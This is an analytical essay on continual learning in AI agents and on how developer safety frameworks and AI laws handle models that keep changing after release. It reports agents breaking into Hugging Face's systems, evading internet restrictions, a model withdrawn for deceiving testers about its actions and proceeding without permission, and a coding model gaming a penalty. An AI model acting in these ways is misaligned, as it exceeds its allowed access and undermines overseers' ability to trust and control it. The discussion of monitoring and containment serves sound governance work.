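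Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix the defects of current agents, including their lack of continual learning and trouble using computers. Transformer also reports that he thinks the field is "three or four or five" major papers away from continual learning. If those papers took the whole decade, they would arrive about two to three years apart.

Some forecasters distinguish long memory from learning a particular job. An agent with an almost unlimited context might arrive in 2026 or 2027 and still be poor at a job's more obscure requirements. Mastering those could take reinforcement learning on the specific problems that agent encounters. A developer could advertise the long memory as continual learning but gain only modest revenue from it.

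Forecasts of continual learning depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a small survey of AI safety researchers, five of seven put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50 percent. One who answered 40 percent would have said about 65 percent for working prototypes that cost, reliability or security kept out of wide use. A small play-money market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, stood at 39 percent in October 2025. Under its rules, a conceptual advance that helps a model lose less accuracy over long contexts could count, even if the model's weights did not change after release.

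| What counts as arrival | Forecasts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful written memory: saved notes make an agent's later work clearly better | Mowshowitz (February 2026): notes and context will be good enough, and this will be clear within the year | Available, with large gains in some cases |
| Regular shared updates: a general model learns from use at least monthly | *AI 2027*: daily updates by early 2027 | Cursor does this for coding models |
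| Customer-specific weight learning: a model retrains repeatedly on one customer's work | None with a date | Available from Trajectory, mostly on open models |
| Human-level learning at a job: six months' experience helps an agent as much as an employee | Amodei: even odds by 2027–2029. Kokotajlo: even odds by the end of 2028. Patel: median 2032. Sutskever: 2030–2045. Karpathy: about 2035 | Nobody has shown it |

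Douglas's prediction could belong in any row, depending on what he meant by "satisfying".

### How much disagreement remains

Douglas expected a solution in 2026, while Karpathy expected to wait until about 2035. Much of this gap exists because they were forecasting different events. Patel forecast an early version in 2026 and human-level learning 5 to 10 years later, which is compatible with both views. For the first three rows of the table, the main remaining question is how soon the large developers will offer what smaller companies already sell.

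The disagreement about human-level learning is real. Patel put his video-editor test to Amodei, who gave it about even odds within one to three years and 95 to 99 percent within ten. A rough way to compare the forecasts is to assume that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If m is the median waiting time in years, the probability of arrival within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

Amodei's ten-year figure then implies a median of 1.5 to 2.3 years, which fits his shorter-term guess. The probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is 58 to 74 percent on his numbers, 50 percent on Kokotajlo's, 29 percent on Patel's, and about 20 percent on Karpathy's if his decade is treated as a median.

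These percentages come with caveats. Kokotajlo expects progress to speed up, so his probabilities aren't constant over time. Karpathy's estimate of a decade covers other defects besides learning. Patel's forecast covers all white-collar work, while Amodei was answering a question about editing videos.

Amodei also predicted a result rather than a method. His AI editor would watch the old interviews, study the history of edits, read the audience's reactions and question the staff. A model with fixed weights could do all of that. If his prediction comes true early, that may be because the agent did not need to learn in the way Patel has in mind.

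### How the predictions for 2026 turned out

None of the latest frontier releases appears to learn from use. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter of 19 November, *AI #195*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and two new Google models. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) adds Meta's Muse Ember, a small model for agents. Neither describes any of these models as updating its weights from its work.

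*Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (Tech.eu, 2 December 2026) reports that the reasoning models companies use still do not learn continuously and need repeated guidance, as new employees do. Devotion's founders have a reason to stress this problem because they sell a remedy. Their product is a second model that learns how an organisation works and improves prompts before they reach a frontier model. The start-up's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, thinks current models fail to learn continuously mainly because of how developers design and deploy them, not because of a fundamental limit.

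| Prediction for 2026 | Result with four weeks left |
|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning probably solved in a satisfying way | Not met if it requires weight changes or human-level learning; arguable if good notes are enough |
| Patel: developers release a partial version and call it continual learning | Mostly right about the substance. Anthropic and OpenAI shipped memory features under the name "dreaming", and Google used "continual learning" for research |
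| Mowshowitz: notes and context are clearly good enough | Partly met. Harvey's results were striking, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit did not rise |
| The play-money market: a major conceptual breakthrough | Probably not met. Google's sleep framework is the best candidate, and under the market's rules a paper is not enough |

Some statements can't be scored because they give no firm date. Amodei's remark of August 2025 had none, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests only that widely deployed learning agents may come "soon". Other forecasts aren't due yet. Amodei's "year or two" runs until February 2028, and the daily updates in *AI 2027* aren't due until early 2027. Cursor already updates its model more often than that, but the model is far narrower than the one in the scenario.

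Progress has been clearest in customer-specific weights, which the forecasters paid little attention to. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, which has 18 employees, has opened its training platform to the public and raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Trajectory competes with Thinking Machines Lab, Prime Intellect and Applied Compute. Small firms using open models, rather than the developers whose predictions attracted attention, were the first to produce an agent that retrains on one company's work.

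### What the forecasters stand to gain

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Investors may pay more for a company that they expect to sell AI employees soon, and they may worry if its models lack an ability that such employees need. Amodei's position in February, that Anthropic would probably solve continual learning and could earn trillions without it, was reassuring on both points. That doesn't make it wrong, but claims deserve more weight when the speaker would lose something if they proved false.

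Fortune reported, for example, that Anthropic's plans for spending on computing power were more cautious than those of its rivals. Amodei told Patel that misjudging by a couple of years when the revenue will arrive could be ruinous. He attributes the caution to slow adoption by customers, not to doubts about the technology. Still, the company has not staked its survival on his most optimistic dates.

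Anthropic's share-offering documents carry more legal risk than a podcast. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz quotes their warning that Anthropic "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If it does, that would favour Kokotajlo's shorter dates. But companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast that acceleration is likely.

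Trajectory's investors also shape the discussion. Sequoia led Trajectory's latest funding round and published Karanam's talk on continual learning. Patel calls continual learning his "hobby horse", and his reputation is now tied to whether it proves important. He has less to gain from its arriving by a particular date, and in his December forecast he gave credit in advance to products that fall short of his standard.

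### Pauses and other reasons to wait

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), reported a further pause. Both pauses followed incidents in which agents had acted outside their limits. OpenAI had nevertheless released the GPT-6.2 models by 19 November.

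Interruptions of this length hardly matter to forecasts measured in years, but they would matter to a product that learns from use. When a developer pauses training on the successor to a frozen model, customers still have the current model. If a product's weights are meant to update every five hours, a two-week pause cancels about 67 updates, and customers lose the improvement they were paying for. That would put pressure on the developer to exempt the product from the pause. A cautious developer may prefer to sell a product that uses written memory, which keeps working when training stops.

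A lasting policy could cause longer delays. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has published a second essay on pacing AI development, with proposals for legislation, and that OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by how well its base models predict text. OpenAI's measure would not include what a deployed agent later learned and stored in its notes or adapter. If a limit were based on this measure, developers might put more effort into learning after release, because it would not count toward the limit.

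Frequent new models are another reason to wait, since lessons trained into one model's weights don't carry over to the next. In February 2026, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought true continual learning might offer little while better base models kept arriving every few months. If pauses or new laws slowed those releases, updating an existing model would become more valuable. The slowdown could therefore delay research on continual learning while increasing the commercial pressure to use it.

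### Date ranges

The ranges in the table are judgements, each with roughly a two-in-three chance of being right. Except in the last row, they are for when a frontier developer first offers the feature to ordinary customers on a general model. Smaller companies and narrow products have offered such features earlier and probably will again.

| Kind of learning | Likely arrival | What the range rests on |
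|---|---|---|
| Written memory | Already available; dependable enough to replace most repeated instructions by 2027–2028 | Existing products, and models' improving use of notes and long contexts |
| Customer-specific updates that repeat without a new order each time | 2027–2028 | Trajectory's service, the low cost of serving adapters, and data rules that favour keeping each customer's lessons separate |
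| Shared updates learned from use, at least monthly | 2027–2029 | Cursor's loop and OpenAI's earlier use of ratings, set against privacy duties and the time that testing takes |
| Live weight updates during use | 2029–2033, probably private to one customer at first | Research on models of up to about 8 billion weights, with high serving costs and no announced product |
| Human-level learning across most office jobs | 2029–2036 | The forecasts by Amodei, Kokotajlo, Patel, Karpathy and Sutskever, which share no data or method |

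The first three ranges are based on things that companies already do, so they are the safest to plan around. The last is based almost entirely on opinion, and a system could reach that standard with notes and a very long context while its weights stay fixed. The range for live updates is the one that new evidence could most easily change. If a Google sleep cycle costs about as much as a full training run, frequent updates will make no commercial sense even if the method works. If it takes only a few minutes of computing per customer, 2029 may be too late an estimate.

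## Checking developers' safety frameworks for reliance on a fixed model version

If frontier developers start shipping model updates learned from use in 2027–2029, they will do so under their safety frameworks. These published policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each capability level requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025, including Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic developed their policies while deploying models as fixed versions.

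An invented example shows what can go wrong when a model keeps changing. In week 0, a developer fully assesses a model, and it scores 40 on a test of cyberattack skills, below the developer's danger threshold of 52. Every Monday the developer ships new weights trained on the past week's use, and the score rises by half a point. The test has a margin of error of two points, so it can't detect a single week's change. The model reaches the threshold in week 24 and scores 53 in week 26. Over the same six months, the share of dangerous requests it refuses falls from 98 to 90 percent, or about 0.3 points a week.

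A developer that compares each version only with last week's will miss a 13-point gain that it would find by comparing with the version from week 0. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the policy's threshold for a significant change.

### What each policy treats as a change

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before release. A model at Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) separately explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU.

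Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, relies mainly on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify those dangers.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a new assessment | A new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing safeguards report covers the risk | Reasonable grounds to think an earlier judgement no longer holds, for example because capabilities "materially change through further post-training" | A public release that is "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
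| Small updates | Covered if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model | No separate rule; similar models can share an analysis |
| Regular checks | No fixed interval | Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models | A Risk Report every 3–6 months on all publicly deployed models |
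| Internal use | Agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them | Some cases, for risks from models evading oversight | Models with significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already covered |
| Training | Safeguards during development at Critical; OpenAI may also choose an earlier checkpoint to test | Assessment "may" take place during development | No approval for each run; Anthropic promises to delay development in certain competitive situations |

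Both developers leave open whether each new checkpoint of a product counts as a new model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases under the Preparedness Framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment is adequate.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

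### The triggers Anthropic dropped

An earlier Anthropic rule suited gradual change better. From October 2024, it required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

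The weekly model would not have set off the compute trigger. If each update used a thousandth of the compute in the original training run, six months of updates would add only 2.6 percent. But the other trigger would have applied after six months, however small each update was, because the rule counted accumulated improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, had similar intervals: a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of progress in fine-tuning.

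Anthropic's interval was originally three months too. Anthropic (2026) records that its teams finished one round of evaluations three days late to improve the tests, and that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work. The policy's changelog adds that the three-month schedule had made teams favour frequent over thorough testing. A developer that struggled to test a model every three months could hardly repeat the same assessment every week.

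The February 2026 rewrite replaced these triggers with the regular Risk Reports and an extra analysis for significantly more capable models. For a weekly learner, the new schedule is at least as frequent as the old one. The rewrite made a larger change to what happens after a bad result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now treats many of the strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It does promise to delay its most capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not consider these hard commitments.

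### How the weekly model fares

Suppose that the developer considers a gain of six points significant. The table shows when each rule would first apply to the model.

| Rule | What the developer compares the model with | First week the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule for incremental updates | What it expected from the update | Never |
| OpenAI's "plausible chance" rule | The danger threshold | About 20, if someone has tested the model |
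| OpenAI's six-month decision | The model at the last report update | 26 |
| Anthropic's extra analysis | All models it has already analysed | 12, if this is its most capable model |
| Anthropic's regular Risk Report | The danger threshold, with whichever version is deployed on a chosen date | Between 13 and 26 |

#### OpenAI

The rule for incremental updates fails because a gain of half a point is neither significant nor unexpected. A footnote in the Preparedness Framework makes the problem worse. If OpenAI has determined that a model is below High, a version fine-tuned from it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Each week's model is fine-tuned from the last, so OpenAI could apply this footnote 26 times in a row without a new assessment.

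The "plausible chance" rule is better because it depends on how close the model is to the threshold. In week 20 the model scores 50, and with a two-point margin of error its true level could already be 52. But OpenAI can know this only if someone runs the test. The framework requires its standard automated tests for covered models, and an update isn't covered until it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so OpenAI would have to rely on a forecast or run tests that the rule does not yet require.

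The six-month decision in the Governance Framework uses the right baseline. OpenAI can skip an update to its report if capabilities have not materially changed "since the last update", and 13 points would be a material change. But the decision comes two weeks after the model reaches the threshold. OpenAI can also skip the update if it plans to release "a more capable model in less than a month". It presumably meant this exception for a model that a newly assessed successor is about to replace. But if a model improves every Monday, the next version is always less than a month away, so on a literal reading OpenAI would never have to update the report.

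#### Anthropic

Anthropic's extra analysis could catch the change as early as week 12, because it compares a new model with those Anthropic has already analysed, which would not normally include last week's model. This works only if the weekly learner is Anthropic's most capable model. A cheaper model that started well behind the best one could gain 13 points without surpassing any model Anthropic had analysed.

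The regular Risk Report would cover the cheaper model too, but its timing leaves a gap. The report describes models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published in week 26, the report could describe the version from about week 22, which scored 51 and was still below the threshold, while customers were already using a version that scored 53. Anthropic may include newer information but does not promise that it will be complete. If the next report came six months later, customers could by then be using a version about 30 updates newer than the one in the previous report.

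The fall in refusals is harder to catch. Anthropic does its extra analysis of a public release only if the model has become more capable, and refusing less often does not make a model more capable. A Risk Report should eventually show the decline, since it covers tests of behaviour and the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but this requires someone to collect that evidence between releases.

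### Whether reports and discretion are enough

The developers' best reply is that gradual change is the easiest kind to manage. OpenAI treats any single test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do and promises to reassess its evaluations as needed. Anthropic reports on every publicly deployed model at least twice a year. Either company can run more tests or pause at any time. On this view, requiring a full assessment after every small update would waste effort that the developer could spend on better tests.

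The reply works quite well for the cyberattack score. The model rises from 40 to 46 by week 12, so a developer that plots the trend can predict that it will reach 52 in about another 12 weeks and use that time to prepare safeguards. The developer would have no such warning if a new model jumped from 40 to 53 in one release.

It works only if the developer runs the test often enough to see the trend, and the policies leave most of that testing to the developer's judgement. OpenAI's Governance Framework already lists the release of an updated model as a possible trigger for a lighter test, but it says only that OpenAI "may" run one. A customer or regulator therefore can't tell from the published policy whether OpenAI would test the weekly model 26 times or not at all. If OpenAI promised to run the lighter test on every update and compare the result with the last fully assessed version, it would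 catch the change in capability without repeating the whole assessment.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related objection. It praises the 2025 version for covering the risks of misaligned models used inside the company, but concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A company's discretion is also least reliable under strong commercial pressure, since the people who would decide to stop the weekly updates work for the company whose customers are paying for them.

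### The training pauses of 2026

Both companies held back training in 2026, for different reasons.

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Besides the break-in, OpenAI cited early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

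Some restarts at OpenAI had no set date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

In September, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models. Days later it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI did so because, in its tests, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

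The cancellation shows that a check before release can work. OpenAI had a finished candidate, an earlier version to compare it with, and a difference large enough to measure. But each version of the weekly model would differ from the one before by less than the tests could detect.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Learning from use happens after this stage, so such a delay would not stop a deployed model from learning. OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning would affect learning from use much more directly, because Cursor's loop and similar products depend on that method.

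OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers had comparable standards.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this goal an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

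The technical guidelines have three parts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- Alignment: developers should check training data for faults, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them.
- Containment: developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models train), using checkpoints from the training run to find gaps.
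- Monitoring: developers should watch for misaligned actions as they happen, keep records that nobody can alter, and automatically pause a run when necessary.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how a training run would be approved under OpenAI's proposed principles. Several senior executives would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The people in charge of the run would also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects.

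#### Why a gate on training suits a learning system

A model that learns on the job has no final version to inspect at a release gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The weekly model would be in training and in external deployment at once. A gate on training still applies, because developers can examine the process that produces the updates even when individual updates are too small to judge.

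The examination would cover which data enters the updates, what the training rewards, who can stop the training, and how much total change the approval allows. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to explain before training why rewarding users' approval would not also encourage flattery. Cursor would have had to explain why Composer could not avoid a penalty by making broken tool calls. Both companies might still have reached the wrong answer, but they would have had to think about the reward before customers encountered its effects.

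Tracing later uses is especially valuable when each model is trained from the last. If a developer discovers that the update in week 10 taught the model something dangerous, the developer has to find every version and adapter that inherited what the model learned.

#### What it leaves out

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and only during training. A developer could also teach a model by fine-tuning it on examples or by self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues showed that self-distillation is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward, so a rule that covered only one of them would be hard to justify. Guidelines for frontier training runs also don't clearly apply to a customer that trains an open model on its own sessions. Written memory needs no training run, yet Harvey's results suggest that better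 notes can greatly increase how much an agent completes.

Approval for a training run also needs an end point. An ordinary run finishes, and the developer writes a new safety case for the next one, but the weekly updates could continue for years under a safety case written about the first month's data. In the example above, the developer could require a new safety case after 13 weeks or a six-point gain, whichever came first.

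Containment is the hardest part to adapt. The guidelines are written for a model that makes its mistakes in a sandbox, where they can't affect anyone outside. An agent that learns on the job makes them in customers' systems, while handling real refunds and code. The developer can isolate the computers that calculate the new weights, but isolating the work the agent learns from would remove what makes on-the-job learning valuable.

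Monitoring could make up for some of this, depending on how often the model learns. Under rules introduced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the concern looks like a serious security violation, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the activity, Help Net Security reports. If the model updates weekly, an hour is short enough to keep a bad session out of the next version. But a model that updates after every interaction could have learned from that session, and from many later ones, before anyone stopped it.

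## Checking what AI laws require when a released model changes

Developers can change their own safety frameworks but not the laws that apply to them. Most AI laws also tie their duties to the release of a version, so the weekly model from the previous section is a useful test case. Its cyberattack score rises by half a point a week and reaches the danger threshold in week 24.

### High-risk systems in the EU

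The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and some medical devices. The furniture retailer's support agent would not normally count as high-risk, but a tool that ranks the retailer's job applicants would. The tool's provider, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the tool against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

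The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that this means a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a think tank, and the paper is part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.

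The European Commission's *Article 43* does not treat changes to systems that "continue to learn" as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined those changes at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time.

Suppose the hiring tool retrains every week on new applications. At first it recommends 30 percent of the men who apply and 27 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.90. The provider's assessment allows weekly retraining as long as the ratio stays above 0.85. If the ratio falls by 0.004 a week, the assessment covers the first 12 updates, but the 13th lowers the ratio to 0.848 and requires a new assessment.

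The exemption's weakness is that providers of most systems of this kind, including hiring tools, carry out the assessment themselves and so set their own limits. CERRE notes that they can choose strategically how broadly to define it, and a provider that chose a limit of 0.70 could make far more updates without a new assessment. It is also unclear how precisely providers must describe changes in advance, since they know what data and training method they will use but not what the model will learn. CERRE thinks learning from user interactions can qualify if it stays within the limits of the risk assessment. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines, and CERRE suggests that it consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though this would add to providers' costs.

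A provider might eventually be able to prove that its updates will stay within limits. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe a method that calculates a region T around the current weights in which every possible version meets a requirement:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here θ′ stands for the new weights, x and y for an input and its correct answer, and φ for a measure of failure. If φ is the error rate and δ is 0.1, every version in the region is right at least 90 percent of the time on average. When training produces weights outside the region, the method moves them back inside, regardless of the training data. The researchers tested it on image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to several languages. The guarantee covers only measurable properties, and only on the kind of data used to calculate the region.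 Because that data is a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong.

#### Feedback loops and starting dates

Article 15(4), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring tool could easily create this kind of feedback loop. If managers interview only the applicants it ranks highly, the next round of training data will show which of those applicants did well but nothing about the people it rejected. The retailer could interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants to give the provider some evidence of the tool's mistakes.

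*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the definition of substantial modification, the exemption or the rule on feedback loops.

Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their designs later change significantly, except that providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could keep learning for years outside the high-risk rules if regulators decide that new weights don't count as a significant design change. It would also have no initial assessment to compare its changes with. This gives providers a reason to release learning systems before the deadline.

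### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice (July 2025), which covers the most powerful models in detail. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

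This suits the weekly model fairly well because, although no single update is material, the standard is whether the original justification still holds. If the developer accepted the risk in week 0 because the model scored 12 points below the threshold, that reason no longer holds by about week 20, but the developer will notice only if it keeps testing. The Code calls for lighter tests at trigger points, such as time intervals, but lets the developer choose those points.

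Like OpenAI's Governance Framework, the six-month rule makes an exception for a developer that will release a more capable model within a month. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models make it harder for a developer whose model learns every week to use this exception indefinitely, because they treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Each weekly update therefore counts as the same model rather than a new, more capable one.

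The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Hardly any customer will reach this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Llama 3 70B required about

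6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the retailer trained the model on 100 million tokens a month, it would use 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations each time and reach the threshold after 50,000 months. The threshold is a poor measure of effect, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

### State laws in the United States

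California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

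The law leaves it to these large developers to decide what makes a modification substantial and to explain their criterion in a published framework. If the weekly model's developer set the threshold at a gain of six points, it would publish new reports in weeks 12 and 24 if it measured from the last report, but would never publish one if it measured from the last version. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own framework, but a weak criterion does not itself violate the law.

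New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The final version closely follows California's law, so the weekly model would raise the same question about what counts as a substantial change. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The weekly model could change twice more in those 15 days before its developer had to report a problem.

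Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. One audit would cover 52 versions of the weekly model, and if it took place in week 0, the next, in week 52, would come 28 weeks after the model reached the threshold. An auditor who could see every update and test result from the year could still find out whether the developer had noticed the trend and followed its own rules. An audit of only the current version would show little about the other 51.

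| Rule | What it would require of the weekly model |
|---|---|
| AI Act, if the model is part of a high-risk system | A new assessment for the first substantial change outside the limits set in advance |
| Code of Practice | A new assessment before release once the old justification fails, around week 20, and normally a report by week 26 |
| SB 53 | A new report whenever the developer's own criterion is met |
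| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| SB 315 | One audit a year |

### What medical devices can teach

Medical regulators have the most experience with approving changes in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices (December 2024) recommends three parts:

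- a description of the planned modifications, including whether the device will make them automatically and whether they will differ between hospitals;
- a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests each version must pass and the way updates reach users;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each modification and the cumulative effect of all of them.

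The FDA authorised one of the first such plans in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take usable pictures of the heart. In one study supporting the application, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise scanned patients using the software, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images. The software has one purpose, and experts can tell whether it succeeds, so its manufacturer can specify in advance what an acceptable new version must do.

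A developer of a general-purpose model could copy much of this by stating which data and training methods it will use, testing every update against fixed limits, and assessing the cumulative effect. For the weekly model, the plan might require updates to stop if the cyberattack score passed 46 or the refusal rate fell below 96 percent. On the example's figures, the falling refusal rate would stop the updates after about six weeks, well before the cyberattack score became a concern.

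A plan for a general-purpose model can't rely on a list of uses, because the same model may write code, advise a patient and negotiate with a supplier, and nobody can test every use or define success in each. As CERRE points out, general-purpose systems have no initial assessment tied to an intended purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a modification. A plan could instead list dangerous capabilities and unacceptable behaviour, but it would miss unanticipated harms. If OpenAI had written such a plan for GPT-4o, it would probably have omitted sycophancy, which the required release tests didn't cover either.

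A plan for one system can also leave out that system's effects on others. In CERRE's hypothetical hospital, one AI system estimates how risky an operation is, and a second uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. An approved update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its estimates now mean something slightly different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Companies that connect several agents could have the same problem every time one of them learns.

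### Gains that rules about models miss

Better rules about changed weights would still leave out improvements that don't come from the weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a June 2026 paper written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, that rules based on testing a model before release become less effective as more of its capability comes from elsewhere. They describe three main sources of "non-model gains":

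- inference gain, from using more computing power to answer a request;
- systems gain, from tools, fine-tuning for a narrow use or a better surrounding program;
- asset gain, from restricted resources such as classified data.

These gains can be large. One method of spending more computation on each answer let a model with 4 billion weights perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper treats continual learning as a likely future source of such gains, and warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour if it learns from malicious data or accidentally loses its safety training.

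The proposed remedy is to keep testing models and add other layers of governance. Developers would monitor models after release and forecast what others could make those models do. Companies that build unusually capable systems on someone else's model would run their own safety tests. Regulators would look at how whole organisations manage risk, and cloud companies might watch for suspicious patterns of use. Society would prepare for failures, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

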